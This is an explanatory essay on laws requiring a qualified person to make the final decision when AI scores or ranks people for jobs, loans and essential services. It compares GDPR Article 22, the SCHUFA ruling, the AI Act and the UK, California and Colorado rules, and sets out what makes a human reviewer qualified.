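# Requiring a qualified human to make the final decision when AI is used in employment, credit and essential services

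## What does it mean to require a human to make the final decision?

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a person, rather than a computer system, must decide matters such as whether an employer hires or dismisses someone, a bank lends to them, or an agency grants or stops their benefit. Artificial intelligence (AI) may still score an applicant, rank candidates, recommend an outcome or draft the decision letter, all of which count as AI input. But a person must make the final decision (some texts write "final determination"), which settles the case unless somebody later challenges it.

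Rules that require a human to make the final decision matter most where an adverse decision does serious harm, namely in employment, credit and essential services. Essential services include public benefits, health cover, insurance, housing, utilities and similar things that people cannot easily do without. Legislators have written versions of this requirement since the 1970s, but the versions differ greatly. Many laws that seem to require a human to decide let a system decide and give a person a smaller role.

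### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank gathers data from her form, her account history and a credit bureau file. A model turns the data into a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. Software compares the score with a cut-off and produces a recommendation, in her case to decline. The next step is the decision itself, which commits the bank. The bank then notifies her of the outcome, and she can challenge the refusal if she thinks it is wrong.

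People can take part at almost any step of this sequence. A credit manager chose the model and set the cut-off before the applicant submitted her form. A clerk may check her payslip against the form. Once the recommendation appears, a loan officer may open the file and follow or override the recommendation. A complaints handler may review the case after the notice goes out. An online lender can also run every step from form to notice without anyone opening her file.

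To determine which of these people decides, Baum and Laux (2026) ask in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* whether the process could produce an outcome without the person. If it could not, the person is a "gate". If the process runs by default and the person can only interrupt or correct it, the person is a "switch". The loan officer is a gate if the bank cannot send a refusal until she acts. If the system sends the refusal unless she vetoes it within ten minutes, she is a switch, though her screen may look much the same. The credit manager shaped thousands of outcomes in advance but decided none of them. The complaints handler becomes involved after the refusal has been made.

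Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so a loan officer who approves 300 recommendations a day without reading them would count as one. She would also be rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's output without assessing it. Baum and Laux say that being in the right position is usually necessary but never enough. The person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make use of that position.

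It can also be hard to say at which step the decision is made. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The score may therefore settle the woman's case before the bank's own staff have anything to look at.

### Three kinds of rule

A human-decision requirement means that a person must make the decision in every case, whether or not the affected person asks for this. Italy adopted such a rule for employers in 2026. As Dagnino explains in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179 requires employers to ensure that a natural person makes the final decision when they use certain high-risk AI systems to form, change or end an employment relationship. A decision made any other way is void. The rule binds only employers, so it would not protect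 loan applicants, and in recruitment it covers only the final choice, not the earlier screening.

Under human review on request, the system may make the decision, and a reviewer reconsiders it if the affected person objects. The model for this is Article 22(3) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. In certain cases, it gives people "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", which is the organisation that determines why and how to use their data. They may also give their point of view and contest the decision.

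An oversight duty applies more to the AI system as a whole than to individual cases. Article 26(2) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Overseers monitor the system and can override or stop it, but the provision does not require them to review any particular case.

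Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applications in a month and 20 applicants object. Under a human-decision requirement, people would have decided all 1,000. Under a right to review on request, they would have reviewed 20. Under an oversight duty alone, they might have reviewed none, provided that competent staff were monitoring how the system performed.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveyed "human-in-the-loop" laws and bills in the United States. Some prohibit "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others call for "oversight", "meaningful review" or "involvement". They also differ on whether a human is provided by default or only on request, and on whether that person takes part in the original decision or the appeal. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice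 decisions, and a Kentucky law of the same year makes human review depend on the level of risk or the type of use. Some bills are weaker still, because any human review, however cursory, exempts the business from disclosing that it used AI. Because the wording is a poor guide, it is safer to ask when the person gets involved, who has to start the process, and whether a decision can take effect without them.

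### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The idea is older than modern AI. It was already in France's data protection law, which CNIL, the data protection authority created by that law, dates to 6 January 1978 in its *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980). The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) prints the final text. Article 2 prohibited courts from basing any decision that involved judging someone's conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions that involved judging conduct could use such processing, but not as their sole basis, so a bank could rely on a profile if it also relied on something else. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

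The milder rule, for administrators and businesses, spread. Article 15 of the 1995 EU Data Protection Directive required member states to give people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The GDPR repealed the directive and replaced Article 15 with Article 22, which applies directly in every member state.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a person had real influence on the decision, though what counts as real influence is much disputed. It also does not cover trivial decisions, even fully automated ones. *Recital 71*, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human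 intervention as examples of decisions that are covered.

Three exceptions follow. An organisation may let a system decide alone if

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Each exception works as a waiver of the restriction. Employers can seldom rely on consent because, as Dagnino observes, it does not normally count between parties as unequal as employer and worker. Lenders and employers have most reason to use the contract exception, and its scope depends heavily on how strictly one reads "necessary".

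The safeguards depend on which exception applies. Under contract or consent, the organisation must offer at least the rights in Article 22(3), which are to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law must provide the safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include human intervention. In its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission says only that the safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. Even where an exception applies, the last paragraph of Article 22 allows an organisation to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and requires safeguards in either case.

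Article 22's requirements therefore depend on whether an exception applies. If none does, the article comes close to requiring a human decision, since a person must have real influence on the outcome before it binds anyone. If the bank can rely on contract or consent, the woman who was refused a loan has only a right to human review on request. In the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the European Union, Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

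### The AI Act regulates these systems without banning them

The AI Act sorts systems by risk and lists high-risk uses in *Annex III*. Point 4 covers employment: recruitment and selection, decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring of performance. Point 5 covers access to essential services: systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them; systems that assess creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; and the triage of emergency calls. Point 5 has no separate entry for housing or electricity, but the Act's preamble justifies the high-risk label for credit scoring partly by its effect on access to housing, electricity and telecommunications.

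The text suggests that a "high-risk" system may make decisions itself. Point 4 covers systems "intended to be used to make decisions" about workers, and some of the European Commission's own examples do so with no human involved. In one, from its *Employment* guidance, an online tutoring platform computes a performance score for each self-employed teacher. The system suspends a teacher's account for a month if the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks running, and closes it permanently if low ratings persist. The Commission treats this as terminating a working relationship and classes the system as high-risk rather than prohibited.

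Where the legislators wanted to rule out decisions by machine alone, they did so explicitly. Article 26 of the AI Act bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of systems that identify suspects from biometric data after the event. It has no equivalent ban for dismissals, loans or benefits. An organisation that uses AI for those must appoint overseers, keep the system's logs and tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Any ban on solely automated decisions in these areas comes from the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the Act.

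The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The grounds given were that technical standards and national authorities were running late and that keeping the old date would raise compliance costs. A scoring model on the market or in use before the new date stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that installs a model in the autumn of 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for years without the Act requiring a human overseer.

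### The strict requirement

People who call for a human to make the final decision often mean something more demanding than any of this. Their position has four parts.

A person must make the final decision in each case, before it takes effect and without the affected person having to ask. A veto window or an appeal does not satisfy the requirement.

A qualified decision-maker needs the competence to judge the case and the AI input, as well as the authority to sign. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but they need not make any decisions. Some American statutes specify a profession. For example, a Washington law that Khan describes requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

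The organisation must be able to show that the person who made the final decision understood the basis for it. If an applicant challenges a loan refusal, for example, the bank must be able to show this about the loan officer who refused her. The AI Act requires organisations to keep system logs for at least six months, but these logs record what the software did and may not show what the loan officer understood.

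The organisation must still have a qualified human make the final decision even when there are many cases, customers want an answer in seconds, or staff are expensive.

Few rules contain all four. Article 22 of the GDPR includes a limited requirement that a person decide, with exceptions, but its text sets no standard of competence for that person. Article 26 of the AI Act sets such a standard but does not specify who makes the decision. Italy's decree comes closer for the employment decisions it covers. Dagnino reads it as removing the contract exception that an employer might otherwise have used, and as entitling workers to an intelligible explanation, given through a human being, of how far the AI system affected the decision and which main parameters it used. He calls the change incremental because Article 22 already led to much the same result where no exception applied.

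## When is a decision the person's and not the system's?

A person may sign a decision that a system has in effect made. The loan officer in the earlier example may sign the refusal herself, but if her bank turns down almost everyone below a certain score, the score determined the outcome before she opened the file. Courts and legislators therefore need to distinguish systems that inform a decision from systems that make one, and they have done so in different ways.

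### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It scores a person by placing her in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries that she said were wrong.

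SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also pointed out that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that producing a score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. OQ had appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the Wiesbaden court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

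The Court considered each condition of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. Most of the argument was about whether a score affects the person seriously enough. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice concluded that such a score affects the person at least significantly. It held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

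The Court also wanted to stop companies from getting around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who face a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank for this information, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it would not have to tell her, because it would not have made a decision.

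As a result, an agency may not produce scores that lenders use in this way unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The Court called the article a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if the affected person never invokes it. The Court also went beyond the article's text by saying that where national law authorises solely automated decisions, the safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention.

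The ruling surprised many businesses. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* reports that companies had assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step, even if that person relied heavily on a score. Noguera adds that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, which the judgment's account of the facts omits. If she is right, the employee's involvement did not stop the score from counting as a decision.

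### A test that depends on what the bank does

Genicot welcomes the result but finds the test hard to apply. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 90%, while another considers the score alongside payslips and often lends to people below that mark. OQ's score of 85.96% would be a decision at the first bank and only AI input at the second, though SCHUFA did the same thing for both. SCHUFA must also give people certain information about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a future customer, who could be a landlord, employer or insurer, will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for.

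An agency could ask its customers how often they refuse people with poor scores, or limit by contract how customers may use the scores. That would help, but the agency would still have to rely on its customers to tell the truth, and the judgment sets no minimum refusal rate. A rate of 98% clearly counts as "almost all cases", but it is much less clear whether 75% does.

The test may be harder still to apply outside lending. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, considers *SCHUFA* an easy case because the evidence showed that the bank's staff had no real discretion. Many of the systems she studied in migration and asylum work do part of a job and leave the rest to an official. She reports that national courts and data protection authorities judge how much discretion remains by looking at what else the official considered, and at training, reporting lines and chains of approval.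 Dutch courts had to do this in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Even if a score or recommendation can be a "decision", the word "solely" in Article 22 still has a purpose after *SCHUFA*. A bank whose officers regularly lend to people with poor scores does not draw strongly on those scores, so a person at the end of the process still makes a legal difference if she changes outcomes. Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer (2023) set out the objection, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, that the broad reading of "decision" may seem to leave "solely" without a purpose, because almost every decision made with software includes some automated step. They favoured the broad reading themselves and thought it absurd that an inconsequential human step should be enough to escape the article.

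### Four ways to word the trigger

"Solely" is only one of the words that legislators have used to say when their rules apply.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists what counts as involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it and weigh it with other information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

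In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed much wider rules than it finally adopted. They would have covered any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to LexBlog's *California's Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November* (2024). The agency's March 2024 draft (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024) gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor". By November the test was whether the output was a "key factor", but the final rules dropped that test too.

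Wording like "primarily relies", associated with California's SB 947 on workplace decisions, is close to the abandoned March draft. A decision meets this standard if the system's output carried more weight than everything else the decision-maker considered.

Colorado uses the broadest of the four terms, "materially influence". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

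Applying the four tests to the same loan refusal shows how they differ. The table applies only the wording of each test to four versions of the €8,000 application, leaving aside where each law applies and whom it exempts. In the last version, the score is a minor factor among several the officer weighs, but she would have lent the money without it.

| Trigger | Nobody opens the file | Officer clicks without reading | Officer reads the file and gives the score most weight | Officer reads the file and the score tips the balance |
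|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Replaces or substantially replaces" | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Primarily relies" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| "Materially influences" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The "solely" and "substantially replaces" tests give the same result in all four versions, which fits Manatt's view that California's final wording moved closer to the GDPR. In the third version, though, the score itself may be a decision under *SCHUFA* if it comes from an outside agency and the bank's officers refuse nearly everyone who scores badly, even though an officer read the file.

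Under the first two tests, the rules do not apply to a bank's own decisions if an officer reads each file and decides, which is what the rules are meant to encourage. But a woman refused by an officer who gave the score great weight has no right under Article 22 to contest the bank's refusal, though she might have had one if software had refused her. Mireille Hildebrandt, writing in Jotwell, sees this as a gap in protection, because automated profiles can shape human decisions on insurance, housing, credit and recruitment without triggering the article.

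Colorado's test avoids that result. The bank would have to explain the system's role within 30 days of the refusal, whether or not an officer had read the file. The woman could then ask for human review, which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's broad trigger brings more decisions under its law, but the law does not forbid the bank to let software refuse her in the first place.

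### The United Kingdom's new rules

The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" but changed the legal consequences of a solely automated decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The new articles are in the British version of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which kept its European title. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

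Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. For most other significant decisions, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or the person's consent to let a system decide. It must instead provide the safeguards in Article 22C by telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, calls this a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. A British bank may therefore let software refuse the €8,000 loan, as long as the applicant can get human review on request.

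LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, explains that human involvement now matters at two points. Before a decision, it determines whether the decision is solely automated, and afterwards it is one of the safeguards. An employer that lets candidates appeal an automated rejection has provided a safeguard, but the appeal cannot make the original rejection a human decision.

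Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future regulation could therefore count a quick sign-off as meaningful involvement, or rule it out.

### What the Commissioner found in recruitment

For a report published in March 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers over about ten months, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed their tools only supported decisions. They said hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went forward.

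The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers with many applications tended to study the high scorers and pay little or no attention to the rest. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had learned in training to review every score, but in practice she reviewed the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that she had rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they were solely automated even though she clicked the button.

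Under the ICO's test, someone must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. This must be true for every candidate, so a company cannot rely on the care it took over the successful ones. The ICO also rejects the argument that the managers and psychologists who helped to design the scoring model count as human involvement, because they did their work long before anyone applied and could not affect a particular outcome.

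The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* classes a rejection as solely automated if a recruitment tool gives each candidate a "fit" score and automatically rejects anyone below a pass mark. A rejection is also solely automated if managers interview the highest-ranked candidates and reject the others by hand without considering each application. A manager who interviews someone face to face and then hires or rejects them has made the decision.

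In another example, an employer asks whether applicants have the right to work in the UK or hold a required qualification, and software rejects those who answer no. The ICO says this is not automated decision-making, because the tool merely carries out a choice that a person made in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the other examples, since a person also chose the pass mark in the earlier one and nobody looks at the rejected applicants in either case. The better explanation may be that these yes-or-no questions leave nothing to evaluate, whereas a fit score requires a judgement about the person. Even so, a human review might have helped an applicant who misread the question or holds an equivalent foreign qualification.

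The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate, or accept that the system decides and provide the safeguards. Both options are lawful in the UK, but only the first would satisfy a human-decision requirement.

### Who decided about the 900?

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for five jobs. Software scores and ranks them, and the 900 lowest-ranked applicants receive a rejection email. Nobody reads their applications or checks the ranking. A recruiter carefully reads the other 100 and hires five people.

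About 90% of the 995 people who received an adverse decision were turned down without anyone looking at their application. The employer may say that its recruiter makes the decisions, but she made them only for the five people she hired and the 95 she turned down.

The recruiter did not decide about the 900, since she never saw them. The manager who told the software to pass on 100 names set how many people would be rejected, but not which ones. The developers built the ranking before any of these people had applied. No person was a gate under Baum and Laux's test, because the process produced 900 rejections without anyone acting on them. The system made the final decision in each case, though the employer is still answerable for letting it do so.

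The legal answer is less certain because it depends on what counts as "the decision". In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) identified five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with both automated and human stages, and all five arise here.

Suppose software rejects 900 of an employer's 1,000 applicants and a recruiter chooses whom to hire from the rest. If the employer made one decision, about whom to hire, then a person was closely involved in it. If it made a separate decision about each applicant, 900 of those decisions were solely automated. Binns and Veale point out that it can be hard to identify the decision, and that a process with plenty of human input overall can still leave one group of people with none. Treating each applicant's case as a separate decision is more convincing, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives its right to each affected person,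 and a rejected applicant doesn't benefit from the recruiter's attention to others.

Another complication is whether the effect must be actual or only possible. The ranking could have ended any of the 1,000 applications but ended only 900. If possible effects count, Article 22 covers the ranking of all 1,000 people, including the five who got jobs. If only actual effects count, the employer cannot tell which applicants the article covers until the software has finished, even though some duties apply before then.

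The two remaining complications are ways that an early stage limits a later one. However good the recruiter's judgement is, she cannot hire anyone from the 900, though she might have preferred one of them. The ranking also determined which 100 people she would compare with one another. A review of only the last step, where a competent person reads files and makes choices, would miss most of what the system did. Italy's decree has this weakness because it leaves out screening.

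Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many such processes. The ICO has since said clearly that, in recruitment, an employer can treat the tool as decision support only if a person decides whether each candidate moves to the next stage. *SCHUFA* supports the same conclusion where the employer buys the ranking from another company, because a ranking that removes 900 people without exception plays a determining role for them. All four trigger phrases would also cover those 900 rejections. They would differ mainly over the 95 candidates the recruiter turned down, and only if the ranking influenced her.

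If the recruiter selected all 900 names and clicked "reject", the decisions would still be the system's. Checking a random sample of 50 might reveal that the ranking was poor, but she would have decided at most those 50 cases. To decide all 900, she would have to consider each application before the rejection went out, which would take 45 hours at three minutes each.

Some systems use human reviewers only for people who are likely to be refused. Palmiotto describes the EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, which will approve applications automatically if its checks find nothing and pass the rest to an official. Only a person can refuse an application. She reads Article 22 as covering the automatic approvals too, because it applies to significant decisions whether they are good or bad for the person. An employer could similarly let software advance strong candidates and have people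 read the other applications, but they would still have 900 to read.

The question is hardest when a person decides every application but a system determines how closely she examines it. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined the higher-risk applicants more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool before a court could hear the case. A rule limited to decisions made "solely" by a system would probably not cover the tool if officials really did assess each application. Colorado's statute might, because it includes outputs that meaningfully alter "how a consequential decision is made". But it exempts administrative routing that does not materially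 influence the result, so an applicant would have to show that the extra scrutiny did.

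## Who is qualified to decide?

A recruiter who considers all 1,000 applications before anyone receives a rejection has made the decisions herself. She may still be the wrong person to make them, because she doesn't know the job, can't tell what the AI's ranking measures, or fears her manager's reaction if she ignores it. Many rules therefore also require the person to be "competent", "trained" or "qualified", but these words give an employer little idea whom to appoint.

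Five conditions together make someone qualified to decide with AI input, and an outsider could check each of them:

1. Knowledge of the subject. She could judge the case without the system. To check, give a loan officer a file with the score hidden and see whether she reaches a decision she can defend.
2. Understanding of the system's output and limits. She can explain what the score predicts and for which applicants it is unreliable.
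3. Access to the underlying evidence. She can open the payslips, the account history and the credit bureau's entries, and the access log shows whether she does.
4. Authority to depart from the output. Her past overrides took effect without a superior reversing them as a matter of course.
5. Enough time and protection to use that authority. Her workload leaves room to read each file, and colleagues who often override the system have not suffered for it.

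A person can meet four of these conditions and still be unable to correct a mistake. If an experienced loan officer cannot open the credit bureau's file, she will not notice that it lists a stranger's debt as the applicant's, however much time she has.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions define human involvement in some detail. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) removed insurance and essential goods and services from an earlier list of covered decisions to make the rules simpler to implement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

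Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes the three parts of the test: understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and having the authority to change the decision. The regulations call the person a "human reviewer" even when she takes part in the original decision.

No business has to appoint such a person, but if it does, its decisions fall outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, it must assess the risks, notify people before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and in some cases let people opt out. In *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, Argento, Gordon and Ray advise employers to weigh the burden of human involvement against the cost of compliance.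 They think involvement may be feasible when a manager evaluates individual employees, but impractical when a tool ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

An employer may refuse to let those applicants opt out if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. For promotions and dismissals, it may refuse if it lets the worker appeal to someone who meets the three-part test and considers what the worker submits. A rejected applicant may therefore have no right under these regulations to have a human involved at any stage.

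The agency's first draft, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), required the person who hears appeals to be "qualified to understand the significant decision being appealed" and its consequences for the consumer, but did not mention the technology. The agency dropped the word "qualified" from the final version, explaining that the rule now listed the relevant qualifications. The final rule requires an understanding of the technology's output but does not mention the subject matter of the decision. Someone who hears an appeal against a dismissal must now know what a performance score means, but the rule does not expressly require her to know anything about the job.

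The final rule is stronger on evidence than the draft, which let the reviewer ignore everything except what the consumer sent in. The reviewer must now analyse other relevant information too.

Commenters disagreed more about time. Some wanted the rule to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time", and warned that the staff who oversee these systems often lack the specialised knowledge to check them. Businesses objected that reviewing everything "relevant" might be impossible, and suggested requiring only that the reviewer have the knowledge to analyse outputs when appropriate. The CPPA rejected both requests in *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to comments. It said that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that nobody has to analyse "all" information.

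That reading is sensible, since nobody can analyse a file in four seconds. But it leaves the agency to argue afterwards about how long a case needed. An express rule would have made employers plan workloads in advance. The reading also doesn't protect a reviewer who uses the time to disagree. The employment law firm Littler expects that adequate review may in practice require written procedures and training, though the test mentions neither.

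### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's definition covers in more detail what the reviewer must understand. The Colorado General Assembly bill, as the state Senate amended it on 6 May 2026, defines "meaningful human review" as review by a designated person who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task and consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the main factors that produced it. The House amended the bill two days later, but the enacted law still uses the term, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

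A small employer could hardly train anyone on the limits of a tool it bought from someone else, so the law requires developers to disclose the tool's known limitations and provide instructions for human review.

The Senate text adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output". A single file can rarely prove that she did, because she may have agreed with the system after assessing the case herself. A record of upholding 400 recommendations out of 400 is more suspicious, though a careful reviewer working with a very accurate system would have much the same record.

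Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear on this question. Article 14(4) requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result. Article 26(2), the oversight duty described earlier, covers how overseers are chosen and supported. The Act does not define the "competence" they must have, and neither provision entitles them to see the documents in a person's file. "Support" could include time, but a bank might also read it as access to a help desk.

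The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) protects people who oversee automated decisions at companies that organise work through an app or website. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. The article also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but it does not repeat the standards of competence and protection for that person, so on this wording a platform could leave the decision to an untrained employee.

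The four texts in the table cover people in different roles. California's test applies to someone involved in a decision or an appeal, Colorado's applies to a reviewer, and the two European texts apply to overseers.

| Condition | California | Colorado (Senate text) | AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Omitted | Omitted | "Competence", undefined | Competence, undefined |
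| Understanding of the system | How to interpret and use the output | Purpose, limits, data categories and main factors | Capacities, limits, output and automation bias | Training, content undefined |
| Access to evidence | Other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence | Omitted | Omitted |
| Authority | Make or change the decision | Approve, modify or override | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override automated decisions |
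| Time and protection | Time implied, protection omitted | Omitted | "Support" only | Enough staff, and protection from dismissal and other penalties |

All four require authority, which is the easiest condition to write into a job description. None expressly requires knowledge of the subject, though a court could read "competence" to include it. An employer could meet California's test with a manager who interprets the output correctly, studies the file and changes the result, and could still dismiss her later for changing too many results.

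### Professional qualifications and training on the tool

Some laws name a profession instead of describing what the person must know. The Washington statute mentioned earlier requires a physician to review an algorithmic denial of a healthcare benefit. A medical licence shows that its holder has studied medicine and passed examinations in it, and a merit appointment shows that a civil servant competed against other candidates for the post, but neither shows that the person understands a particular model.

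Suppose an insurer's model predicts that a patient will need 16 days of rehabilitation. A physician reads the notes and sees that on day 16 the patient still cannot climb stairs. She may not know that the prediction is an average for similar past patients, few of whom lived alone. A person trained to use the model knows this, but cannot tell from the notes whether it is safe to send the patient home. The physician can better catch an error about this patient, while the trained operator can better catch one that affects every patient who lives alone.

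Experts in a subject do not automatically understand AI. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a statistics course. All eight had the expertise to teach the course. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of AI at 3.5 on average, and their understanding of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at 3.25. Eight self-ratings are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the general point.

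Training on a tool does not teach the subject either, and long use may weaken what a person already knows. Faas and colleagues use Baum and Laux's distinction between people who form their own judgement and people whose judgement partly depends on how the system represents a case. A claims handler who has only ever seen claims as risk scores has nothing to compare a score with. An underwriter who learned the trade before the software arrived can compare a score with her own judgement, but she may lose that skill after years of following recommendations. An organisation would therefore need to retest the first condition periodically.

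Professional status can also offer some protection. A physician answers to a licensing body as well as to the insurer, which gives her a reason to refuse to sign something she believes is wrong. Civil service rules often make dismissal harder, while a certificate from a software vendor offers neither kind of protection.

An organisation could divide the two kinds of knowledge between a professional and a specialist who advises her on the system. The professional would still need to understand the system well enough to know when to ask for advice and to weigh the answer.

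### Authority on paper

The remaining three conditions depend less on whom the organisation appoints than on how it treats her afterwards.

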